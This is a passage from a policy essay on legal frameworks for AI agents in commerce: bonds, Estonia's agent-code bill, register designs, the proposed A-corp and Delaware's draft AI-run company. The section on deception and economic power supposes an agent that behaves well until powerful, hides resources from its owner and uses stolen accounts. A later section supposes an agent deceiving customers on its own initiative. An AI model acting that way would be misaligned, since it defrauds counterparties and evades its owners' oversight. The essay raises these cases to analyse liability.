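These measures may not help with a $1,200 deposit if arbitration costs too much. The AAA already has an AI arbitrator that reviews submissions and drafts awards, which it first designed for construction disputes argued only on documents (Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*). Human arbitrators still make the final decisions, and it is unclear how much automation federal arbitration law allows, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A similar service for small purchases might make the café's claim worth bringing.

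Signed records won't settle every dispute. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes a dispute procedure for deals between agents on the premise that valid cryptographic proof doesn't show that a party has fulfilled its contract. A signed delivery receipt can show that two boxes arrived at the café, but someone has to plug in the machines to find out whether they work.

An arbitrator also can't seize the wholesaler's property. If the wholesaler ignores the award, the café must ask a court to enforce it, and the wholesaler may have nothing left to take. The café would do better to agree beforehand that whoever holds the bond will pay if the arbitrator rules in its favor. It could then recover its $1,200 without going to court or waiting for the wholesaler to cooperate.

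## Entering agents in a public register

A bond is more useful to a buyer or seller who can find out about it before the deal. A public register is a list that strangers can consult, like a land or company register, and an entry could show them who is responsible for an agent and whether any money backs it. In November 2026 Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a code for the agents acting on their behalf. Scholars and engineers have proposed other registers, and the proposals differ even on what an entry describes.

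### Five choices in designing a register

An entry can describe an agent, the person or company behind it, or a deployment, meaning a model, its instructions and its memory running together. An entry for a deployment would help an investigator most, but the procurement-software firm would have to amend it with every update. If each agent needed its own entry, the twelve copies of the café's buying agent might need twelve entries. An entry for the café chain could stay the same for years, and the chain is also the party that will owe the $3,600.

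A state or a private body could keep the register. A state already records births and companies, so it can check whether an applicant exists. A private body can work across borders more easily, but if it depends on registration fees, it loses income each time it turns away a doubtful applicant.

An agent that nobody notices can stay off even a compulsory register. Forter found that most agent orders now go through ordinary store pages, where a seller may not realize that an agent is placing the order. Voluntary entry attracts mainly people with nothing to hide, but it could become nearly compulsory in practice if enough wholesalers refused credit to unregistered agents.

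The keeper must also decide who may look up the principal. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. A register of agents could let anyone confirm that an entry exists but give the principal's name only to somebody with an unpaid claim. That would be too late for the wholesaler, which wants the name before it grants credit.

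The last choice is whether an entry records a fact or creates a legal status. Germany's commercial register does both. A German business that gives somebody a *Prokura*, a broad authority to act for it, has to register it, but the authority begins when the business grants it, and the entry only records it. A German limited company, by contrast, does not exist as such until it is entered in the register. German lawyers call the two kinds of entry "declaratory" and "constitutive," the same words international lawyers use for the two theories of recognition.

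### Estonia's agent code

On June 17, 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal from his AI advisory board to create "AI ID codes." With a code, an agent could act for a person, company or organization within limits that others could verify and audit (Government of Estonia, *Prime Minister Michal*, 2026). The user might allow it only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a fixed amount. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose as sparing people from giving an agent their entire digital identity.

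In its statement, the Estonian government described the powers a user can delegate to an agent and stressed the need to know who is ultimately responsible. It did not announce legal rights for agents or make them members of society. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, quotes two claims that it had: Bloomberg's headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers," and a former Estonian minister's reference to the world's first official non-human member of society. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* made the milder claim that an agent is now an identity in Estonia. That claim had better grounds, since the government had promised "digital identities for AI agents."

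Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all use to file their records. The code isn't secret. Ilves calls it an address, not a lock, because knowing someone's code is useless without that person's ID card or phone and its PINs.

Estonia also has a well-developed system for delegation. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under their own name, with rights that the company has granted. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each mandate links the code of whoever grants the authority to the code of whoever receives it, and states its scope and end date. Software has no such code, so an agent that files the same tax return has to use its owner's login, and the tax office sees only the owner.

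In the design that Ilves describes, a person would request a second code for their software. It would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with 9, so that people could recognize it at a glance. (The first digit of a personal code gives the holder's sex and century of birth, and nobody alive has a 9.) A separate register would hold the new codes and link each one to its owner. The code would not belong to any particular agent. Ilves cites the Estonian technologist Taavi Kotka, who points out that one person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. That person needs one identity to entrust to all of them, and can keep it when the software changes. Ilves presents this as a personal view of a public discussion, not as government policy.

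*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости, says that the government allowed 12 days for consultation on the bill that followed, and that practitioners, state agencies and lawyers all criticized the draft. At first, companies as well as individuals were to register agents, and each person could have several. By late October, the government had limited the plan to individuals, with one agent each, and would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

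The limit of one code per person matters little if the code represents all of that person's software, as Ilves and Kotka suggest. If it represents only one program, anyone who uses two agents will have to leave one unregistered.

The most serious criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Cybernetica advised the ministries not to approve the draft, and none had by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved it.

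Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to an Estonian ID card. Ansper warned that overall security could get worse if agents received broad authority from people but had weaker protection than people have.

Ansper's point is hard to answer, because a code that works as an address can't also prove who is using it. A fraudster could type somebody else's agent code into a message as easily as the café chain's name. A partial answer is that the technical work could follow separately. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes RIA's innovation project on how public services can verify an agent's authority and trace its actions. But a register that opens before the signing tools are ready would give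 people a new number to trust without a way to check who is using it.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, defended the bill by pointing out that people already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy flights, and that some give them their credit card details. She said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. This was a considerable retreat from June, when the government itself spoke of "digital identities for AI agents". The new position is sounder because it keeps attention on the person who can be held responsible.

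Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on November 12. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a unique agent code. Its stated aims are to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to make sure that agents' actions are safe, controlled and linked to a particular person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Supporters called it a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt. Parliament, the Riigikogu, still has to pass the bill before it becomes law.

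If the café chain and the wholesaler were both Estonian, the June plan would have covered their purchase, but the first version of the November scheme would not, because the chain is a company. The purchasing manager could register a personal code and let the buying agent use it, but the entry would then identify an employee who does not intend to pay for the two espresso machines personally. The wholesaler would still need proof that the chain had authorized the manager. It might also be unable to look up the code, since Daily Baltic describes the register as a way for authorities to check whom an agent acts for and does not mention sellers.

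### A different number for every seller

The license-plate scheme that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe would reveal much less by default. It would use pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, so each seller would see a different number for the same buyer.

OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one website with an account from another, suggests a way to make such numbers. Applied to the café, the registry would take the chain's account number, the wholesaler's name and a secret that only the registry knows, and compute a hash H of all three:

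identifier = H(café's account, wholesaler, registry's secret)

The same inputs always give the same number, so the wholesaler recognizes the café when it orders again. A coffee roaster that sells to the same café gets an unrelated number. The two sellers can't match their records to work out what the café buys, and without the secret they can't derive its account from the numbers.

This would help against the five hundred fake cafés, but only if the registry computes the number from the principal's account, so that all five hundred orders reach the wholesaler under one number. If the registry computed it from each agent's account, a fraudster with five hundred agents would look like five hundred customers.

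The drawback is that sellers can't warn one another. A buyer that has failed to pay forty sellers looks new to the forty-first. The registry can see all the accounts, so it could collect complaints and attach a count of unpaid orders to every number it issues for that buyer. It would then have to decide which complaints are genuine, which is much more work than computing hashes.

For a $4,800 order on credit, the wholesaler would probably ask the registry for the café's name as well, which the scheme allows. The café could refuse and pay in full in advance.

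### Bonds, chips and common formats

Kevin Werbach, who proposed a bonded tier for registered agents, sets out a three-tier register in *Agents, Inc.* Tiers are attractive because a register can require little of an agent that buys coffee beans and more of one that takes large deposits.

A bonded entry is the most valuable kind to the wholesaler, but it needs to show both the size of the bond and how much of it other deals already rely on, a figure that can change by the minute. Suppose the café's agent has a $10,000 bond, and nine sellers, including the wholesaler, are each owed $3,600 by the café. If the café fails, they share $10,000 against claims of $32,400, and the wholesaler gets about $1,110. An entry that listed only the $10,000 bond would have made the wholesaler's order look safe.

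Another proposal would base the register on hardware. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. A register that ties entries to security chips can limit each chip to one entry, which makes fake entries expensive. If the cheapest computer with a suitable chip cost $30, registering five hundred fake cafés would cost $15,000.

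But the wholesaler would learn very little from the chip about who wants espresso machines, because the chip identifies only a computer, perhaps one that the procurement-software firm rents in a data center with thousands of other customers.

A single flaw can also compromise many hardware keys at once. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips on Estonian ID cards that could let an attacker calculate a card's private key from its public key, and Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. A register of agents that relied on one maker's chips would need a plan for what to do if all of them became insecure.

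China has a national standard on connecting agents. A common standard can let one company's software find and read another company's entries, so the wholesaler wouldn't need a separate program for each supplier of buying agents. However, using a standard format doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

The table compares what five of these designs, counting Estonia's two versions separately, would have told the wholesaler when the $4,800 offer arrived.

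| Design | What the wholesaler could learn about the café's agent | A fraudster's easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's June plan | That it acts for the café chain, and perhaps how much it may spend | Copy a real code, if sellers don't also ask for a signature |
| Estonia's November bill, first stage | Nothing about the chain, since only individuals can register | Pay people to lend their codes |
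| Pairwise identifiers | Whether this buyer has ordered before, and who it is if the wholesaler asks the registry | Register a shell company |
| Bonded tier | That there is money to claim against | Post one small bond and run up many debts |
| Hardware register | Which machine sent the order | Rent or buy more machines |

### Fake and outdated entries

A register that doesn't check its entries soon fills with junk, as Ethereum's open registries have. State registers have had this problem too. For years Britain's company register did not check who was filing, and in 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed thousands of company owners under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born. The same year, Kevin Brewer became the first person in Britain convicted of filing false information. He had registered a company in the name of the business secretary, Vince Cable,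 and then written to tell him how easy it was. New directors have had to verify their identity only since November 2025.

Estonia would start from a much stronger position, because the state already knows who each resident is. If each code is tied to a verified person, a fraudster can make only one entry per real person. Criminals recruit people to lend out their bank accounts and would presumably do the same with agent codes, but recruiting people costs more than writing a script.

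Entries also go out of date. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that as many as a third of the records for the roughly 357,000 aircraft on its register were inaccurate. It replaced registrations that never expired with ones that owners had to renew every three years, and later extended the period to seven. Aircraft last for decades and rarely change hands, but an entry that named an agent's model and version could be wrong within weeks. This is another reason to register the principal and record the software in the wholesaler's receipts instead.

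Somebody still has to bear the loss when an entry is wrong. Suppose the café ends its buying agent's authority on Monday but doesn't tell the register until Thursday, and the agent orders two machines on Tuesday. Under German law, if a business withdraws a *Prokura* but the change isn't yet on the register, it can't use the withdrawal against an outsider who didn't know about it. Under such a rule the café would have to honor Tuesday's order, so it would have good reason to report promptly.

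The rule is harsher if the café reported on Monday and the keeper took until Thursday to update the entry. England's land registry compensates people who lose money through its mistakes. The keeper of a register of agents could do the same, which would give it a reason to update entries within minutes.

German law also prevents a business from enforcing private limits on a *Prokura* against outsiders. If the café gave its agent a similar authority and registered it, the $7,200 order would bind the café despite the secret $5,000 limit. A café that wants to rely on a limit should choose a narrower kind of entry that at least discloses that a limit exists.

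### Agents registered abroad

The wholesaler will often receive orders from agents that are registered in another country or not registered at all. It can treat a foreign entry as evidence, as a court might, or its own country's registrar can agree to accept foreign entries automatically.

When registers automatically accept each other's entries, people have a reason to choose the easiest one. Shipowners have done this for a century by registering vessels in countries with low fees and light rules. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, but does not define the term, and the practice continues. With ten such registers of agents, a fraudster would need to fool only the one with the weakest checks to be accepted by all ten.

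The International Court of Justice faced a related problem in the *Nottebohm* case (1955). Friedrich Nottebohm, a German who had lived in Guatemala since 1905, became a citizen of Liechtenstein in October 1939 and then returned to Guatemala. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy and took his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf. The court rejected the claim, holding that Guatemala did not have to accept his new citizenship as a basis for it because he had no real connection with Liechtenstein. The court did not decide whether he was a citizen under Liechtenstein's own law.

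A business could apply the same reasoning to an agent. An entry in a small country's register may be valid there, but if the principal has no office, staff or assets in that country, the entry doesn't give the wholesaler anyone to pursue.

The European Union has a more workable model for acceptance between registers. Member states must accept each other's approved electronic IDs for access to public services, but only if the ID is at least as secure as the service requires. The rule uses three levels of assurance (low, substantial and high) and doesn't require anyone to accept the lowest. Registers of agents could copy this by grading how carefully each one checks its applicants. The wholesaler might then give $5,000 of credit on an entry from a careful foreign register and ask for full payment on one from a register that checks nothing. Ansper's criticism would matter here too, because an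 Estonian agent code without strong signing would deserve a low grade abroad.

### When the other side's agent was never registered

A declaratory register, like recognition in the declaratory theory, only records what is already true. If the café's agent has no entry, the café is still bound by what the agent ordered, but the wholesaler has to prove the agent's link to the café by other means, such as the deposit, the emails or the operator's logs.

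A strictly constitutive register, under which an order has no effect unless the agent that placed it has an entry, would be much harsher. Suppose the wholesaler sets aside two machines for three weeks, and a rival cuts its price to $4,300 during that time. The café points out that its agent was never registered, takes back its $1,200 and buys from the rival, saving $500. The café could have known from the start that it could cancel, while the wholesaler might find out only when it tried to collect. Some buyers would leave their agents unregistered on purpose to keep that option.

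The café could also lose out if the selling agent had no entry in the register. It might be able to reclaim its $1,200, but it could not demand the machines or the extra $300 they would cost elsewhere.

None of the designs described here needs a rule that voids deals made by unregistered agents. Registering Estonia's code is optional, and Vahtras describes the code as a way to tell a person from a machine acting in that person's name, which is a declaratory function. Under Hadfield and colleagues' scheme, a counterparty can ignore the identifier. A hardware register only identifies machines. A bonded tier does create a fund, which doesn't exist until somebody pays into it, but a seller that deals with an unbonded agent loses only the fund and keeps its contract. The danger comes from making entry compulsory under any of these designs and then declaring unregistered deals void. On the reasoning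 of the Namibia opinion, non-recognition should not harm people who did nothing wrong.

A register could go further and make the agent itself responsible. In slides from a 2026 workshop at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, a speaker notes that law has created artificial persons before, from Roman towns to the modern company, but considers legal capacity for agents impractical and "at the very least premature." The slides include a chain of excuses in which everyone from the model's trainer to its buyer declines the blame, and the agent apologizes for being "just nobody." The alternative is to make existing people and companies clearly accountable for their agents, with help from technical standards. A register that links each agent to its principal fits that approach.

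Even where registration does create a status, the law can protect outsiders. People who do business in the name of a German limited company before it is registered are personally liable for its debts, so the other side can claim against them instead of the company.

American states generally bar an out-of-state company that does business without registering from suing in their courts until it registers. In the meantime, its contracts remain valid and others can sue it. A similar penalty would suit agents better than voiding their deals. If the café had ignored a duty to register its buying agent, the wholesaler could still collect its $3,600, but the café would have to register the agent before it could sue over a faulty machine.

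## Giving an agent its own legal entity

A register can show who is responsible for an agent, but the agent still can't own or owe anything. A legislature could go further and let an agent run a company that has no human managers and is liable for its own debts.

### What legal personality consists of

Legal personality is the capacity to have rights and duties in one's own name. For a business, it mostly means being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law can grant these powers separately. A child can own a house but can usually back out of a contract. In maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, although the ship owns nothing and can't make contracts.

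Companies have all four powers because it would be impractical to deal separately with each person behind them. If the wholesaler had 300 shareholders and no legal personality, the café might have to work out which of them owed it two espresso machines. The company that took the deposit still owes it after its shareholders and staff change. Arbel and colleagues add that a court can hold a company responsible even when nobody knows which employee was at fault, which gives the company a reason to supervise all of them.

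Limited liability, which stops a company's creditors from taking its owners' personal property, is a separate choice from creating a legal entity. In most American states, a general partnership can own property and be sued in its own name, but the partners are still personally liable for its debts.

Agents already run businesses inside ordinary companies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires employees. It is less clear whether an agent could run a company with no human in charge. John Nay, who heads the AI company Norm Ai, argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent it. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that an agent probably couldn't start a limited liability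 company (LLC) there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules (Government Technology).

### A company that people own and AI agents run

The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would have all four powers. Humans would own it and AI agents would manage it. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable if they used the company for fraud or left it with too little money.

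The owner would give a private key to a managing agent, and every act of the A-corp would have to carry a digital certificate made with that key or a more limited one. Only acts with a certificate would legally count as the A-corp's. Those acts would bind it, and it couldn't argue that one of its agents exceeded its authority, because the law would recognize no actor below the A-corp. The managing agent could give one helper a token to spend up to $100, and another a token that only lets it look things up.

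If the wholesaler were an A-corp, under this rule the café wouldn't have to worry that a sales manager might disown the $300 discount. But the rule is harsh on owners, since a thief with the main key could bind the company to anything.

A public register would hold each A-corp's public keys and could list what each key may do, up to what amount and until when. A seller could then check an agent's authority in well under a second. But if the café's buying agent worked through an A-corp, the register could reveal the $5,000 limit that the café wants to keep secret.

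Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to ask for A-corps voluntarily, but not often enough. Some people harmed by AI agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van, never chose to deal with them. Agents can also present false credentials, and some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity. Others would rather not check, because it is hard to blame a business for something it didn't know.

The proposal would therefore legally require agents that take economically significant actions to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to verify the agents' credentials. A business that failed to verify them might share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

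These duties could change who owes the wholesaler its $3,600. At present the café does. If the law required the café's buying agent to act through an A-corp with limited liability, the wholesaler might have a claim against the A-corp alone. Arbel and colleagues point out that agency law would still bind people who authorize an A-corp to negotiate for them. Who owes the money would depend on whether the A-corp bought the machines for the café or for itself, so the wholesaler should get that in writing before shipping them.

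### Whether scarce resources would keep an A-corp's goals stable

The A-corp is also supposed to provide thick identity, a lasting actor with goals of its own that the law can reward or punish. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it needs resources, above all computing power.
2. In an A-corp the company holds those resources, so a court can take them away.
3. The agent with the main key will therefore share control only with agents whose goals match its own.
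4. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and close, so the survivors will be those whose agents work toward the same ends.

Suppose one copy of an agent has the key and instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first might let the second book a car to the airport, but not the Copenhagen flight.

No A-corp exists yet, so the argument can only be judged on its reasoning. The first step is convincing for an agent that will manage a warehouse for years. It is much weaker for an agent whose task ends within days, since that agent gains nothing from money the company has afterward.

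The second step depends on the owner, who could withdraw the profits or close the company at any time. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its agents spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, an agent could lose its resources however well it behaved.

A court also can't take more than the company has. Suppose an A-corp can keep a $1,200 deposit without delivering anything. If the buyer proves it, the A-corp must return the deposit and pay a $3,000 fine. Leaving aside future business, cheating pays on average when

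(1 − p) × 1,200 > p × F

where p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine the A-corp actually pays. An A-corp with $10,000 of its own can pay the full fine, so cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 29%. An A-corp with $500 can lose only that $500, so cheating pays at any chance below 71%. The threat is weakest against the companies most likely to default.

The fourth step shows at most that surviving A-corps will be well coordinated, which doesn't make them honest. An A-corp that keeps deposits and rarely gets caught may outlast one that refunds them, and agents who all cooperate in a fraud have very stable goals. The argument therefore supports a minimum capital requirement more than relying on competition. Even if the resource argument failed, an A-corp would still connect an agent's acts to a company and its owner.

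### Replies on deception and economic power

One objection is that an agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do what it wants, and that an A-corp would help it collect the resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts should be able to see and seize what it collects. They also argue that a lawful way to gain resources would give the agent something to lose by going rogue, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to oppose it if it did. They don't claim this would solve the whole problem.

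The reply works only for resources that the agent keeps in the A-corp. An agent that plans to deceive its owner has good reason to keep some elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, which would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy any. That seems right for reputable sellers, but an agent could still use stolen accounts.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that legal personality would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. He was responding to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whose government sent Congress a bill on May 29 to create "Automated Companies" run by agents. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agents are entering those systems with or without legal personality, and that the choice is whether they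 do so anonymously. They also criticize Argentina's bill because, although it would make an automated company liable for the harm its agents cause and require "Automatizada" in its name, it has no register of keys and doesn't require the company to disclose its real owners.

On inequality, they argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, and voters could keep them out of critical industries. This assumes that voters stay in control while the companies grow richer. American companies can already spend to influence elections, and an A-corp with the same right could campaign against the taxes meant to restrain it. A legislature can grant some legal powers without others, so it could try to withhold that right, but the Supreme Court has protected corporate political spending since 2010.

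### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has gone further than any other American state toward creating such an entity, though its plan is still a draft. On July 23, 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the secretary of state to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). In a regulatory sandbox, businesses can test something new under supervision without following every rule that would normally apply.

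The Delaware General Assembly's resulting draft bill of June 2, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

| Subject | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Owner | A single "member," which in the sandbox must be a Delaware company or other entity, not an individual |
| Manager | An AI agent, which must document each of its actions in a signed record |
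| Capital | Enough to pay debts as they fall due, plus a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets; the member must add money if the company falls short |
| Customers and suppliers | Companies and other organizations only, not individuals |
| Notice before dealing | The member's name and contact details, the registration number, the liability shield, the test's end date, the lack of state endorsement, and where to complain |
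| Member's liability | None for the company's debts merely because it is the member; it can be liable for fraud, willful lawbreaking, or business it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose |
| Banking | Not allowed |
| Duration | 30 months for the sandbox and up to 24 for each test; the act expires 36 months after it becomes law |

A committee of ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. Four would be the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission, or their delegates. The other six would be appointees, including two lawyers and two people with AI experience. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court. The chief justice's seat is awkward because appeals in disputes over an AIC's deals would normally end up in the Delaware Supreme Court.

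The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved, and the company could appeal only to the same committee. A creditor could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in business disputes, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital. Applicants must explain in advance how they would meet or transfer their obligations if a test ended early, so an AIC couldn't drop the café's order on its last day.

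The draft also answers a question UNCITRAL left to judges. If the café's agent told an AIC's selling agent about the $5,000 limit, the AIC would be presumed to know it, even if no human had read the message. The law would also presume that the selling agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. These rules would make it much easier to prove that the selling agent had knowingly pushed the café's agent over its limit.

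Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, arguing that a ban would fail and that autonomous businesses would move abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, whereas a legal entity gives injured parties a defined target. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the rules for participating companies, so Nay is not a neutral judge of them. Delaware also has an interest in the plan, since nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there and their fees and taxes are a large part of the state's revenue. State senator Stephanie Hansen said that the sandbox would put Delaware "ahead of other states" (Delaware News).

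Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's article differs from the draft on one of the four powers, the power to sue. They write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction," but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. An agent that could buy and sell machines for the company therefore couldn't sue a customer.

### Public records and the congressional inquiry

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the sandbox as a way to test autonomous commerce "in daylight." Much of the information would reach only officials, however. An AIC's founding certificate would be public, including its member's name, but the draft exempts the records participants submit to the sandbox's regulators, including periodic reports on their tests, from Delaware's public-records law.

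The regulators could share these records with other agencies and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Trade secrets may justify some of this secrecy, but it is harder to see why the café shouldn't be able to find out, before it pays a deposit, how many customers have complained about an AIC.

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into Delaware's plan. In the title of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, he cited "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency." Comer wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the proposed company, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). It is unclear whether Meyer has replied.

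Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of November 19. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### A $1,200 debt and a company with $500

Suppose the wholesaler is an AIC. It took the café's $1,200 deposit on March 8, but the machines never arrived, and the AIC now has $500 and no stock. Under the draft, only the AIC owes the debt, so the café starts with a $1,200 claim against an entity that has $500.

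The café might not get even that. Every AIC owes the state a tax of $1,000 a year, which is paid before its other debts if the company is insolvent. An AIC that closes must pay the full tax for that year, so if the wholesaler hasn't paid it yet, the state takes the $500 and the café gets nothing.

The member's duty to add capital is therefore the café's best hope. The company's assets must exceed its debts plus the minimum amount. The draft doesn't give a figure for that minimum, but suppose it is $10,000. With $1,200 owed to the café and $1,000 to the state, the calculation is:

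1,200 + 1,000 + 10,000 − 500 = $11,700

The member must put in more than $11,700, which is more than enough to repay the café. If the member refuses, the draft lets a creditor enforce the duty on the company's behalf. Ordinary LLC law gives the café much less, because an LLC's owners generally have no duty to add money when the company runs short.

The café might also be able to sue the member directly. The draft protects the member from claims that the company was merely the member's instrument, but only if the company had adequate capital "at the time of the alleged action or omission." If the AIC was already short of money on March 8, the member loses that protection. If it had $20,000 that day and only $500 on March 29, the two sides could argue over whether the relevant date was when it took the deposit or when it failed to deliver. If the member had knowingly taken out money that the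 company needed, the member would have to return the excess.

So under the draft the member should pay, but the café may still not be repaid. The member may also be a company with limited liability. It must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to keep any for itself afterward. Bankruptcy wouldn't cancel its duty to contribute, but it might have no money left. By dealing with the AIC after receiving the required notice, the café would also have agreed to bring any dispute in the Court of Chancery, where a lawsuit would probably cost more than $1,200.

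The café would learn about the liability shield from the required notice, but not how much money the AIC had. The committee could add that to the list. Until it does, the café should ask for a bond or the member's written guarantee before it pays a deposit.

### Whether the company is a liability shield

In 2017 Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use legal personality for AI to escape responsibility for what their systems do. The European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider making some advanced robots "electronic persons." More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not pursue it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because, in his view, they would be useful mostly for crime.

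But a dishonest wholesaler can already hide without an AIC, by forming an ordinary Delaware LLC with no minimum capital and letting an agent handle the sales. The draft gives the café more protection than that arrangement does.

An AIC has no human manager. A person who runs an LLC and takes deposits for machines that don't exist is personally liable for the fraud, whatever happens to the company. If an agent does the same thing on its own initiative, no person has committed the fraud, and the member can truthfully say it knew nothing. Under the draft, even if the company had adequate capital, the member is liable if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud" or to break the law willfully, or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Neither ground clearly covers a deception the agent devised by itself while selling espresso machines, which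 is the company's stated business. A legislature could fill this gap by making the member liable for deliberate deception by its agent, up to some multiple of the company's capital.

An AIC with $500 is in some ways like Transkei, which had its own government but depended on South Africa's money. Governments that refused to recognize Transkei continued to hold South Africa responsible, and if the member guaranteed the AIC's debts, the café could hold the member responsible in much the same way. If a state grants a company legal personality before it can pay its own debts, the recognition is premature and creditors bear the losses. Delaware's draft reduces that risk by excluding individuals and setting an end date, but a small café chain counts as an organization and gets no special protection.

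### Laws and arguments against AI personhood

Idaho passed a law in 2022 under which AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment "shall not be granted personhood." Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. Both laws also cover natural features, such as bodies of water, that campaigners elsewhere have tried to give legal rights. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by barring AI from owning property or managing a company.

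It is unclear whether Idaho's or Utah's law would affect an AIC from Delaware, because the legal person would be the company, and a court could treat the agent as an unusual kind of manager. The Ohio bill targets arrangements like Delaware's much more directly. If a court in one of these states refused to recognize an AIC, the café might benefit, because the court could treat the company as an instrument of its member, much as the House of Lords treated East Germany in *Carl Zeiss*, and let the café collect from the member.

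Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard object to company-style personality for a different reason. In a 2025 paper they compare three ways the law could classify future AI systems:

- as objects, which they consider adequate for the systems of 2025
- as fictional persons, like companies, with rights that a legislature can take away
- as persons with a legal identity of their own, like humans, with rights that it can't take away, such as due process

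They tentatively favor legal identity for at least some advanced systems because they think it would fit best with the rest of the law. They argue that fictional personhood would solve some problems but create others and wouldn't last, and that mixtures of the three would make the law less coherent.

Their argument matters most if some future systems have interests that deserve protection for their own sake. An AIC wouldn't protect such a system, since Delaware requires every applicant to be able to shut its agent down. But the café's problem is about money, and the right to due process wouldn't help an agent refund a deposit.

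Joel Leibo and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also from 2025. Like Hadfield and colleagues, they see personhood as a bundle that a community confers and can split up for practical ends, not as a fact to discover about an AI system. An agent might get only the parts that let others sanction it when a contract goes wrong. Alexander and colleagues' warning about mixtures is a fair challenge to this, but the law already splits the bundle for children and ships without much trouble.

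Splitting the bundle would also allow a more modest law than one creating an AIC. It could let buyers claim against a fund attached to the selling agent, without giving the agent the power to own or to contract. Maritime law similarly lets creditors have a ship seized, and they can often pursue its owner at the same time. Under such a rule, the café could take the $500 from the fund and still sue the wholesaler's owner for the other $700.

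## Choosing how much recognition to give

Before its own agent answers the first message, the wholesaler has to decide what status to give buying agents, and it can err by giving them too much recognition or too little.

### Too much recognition and too little

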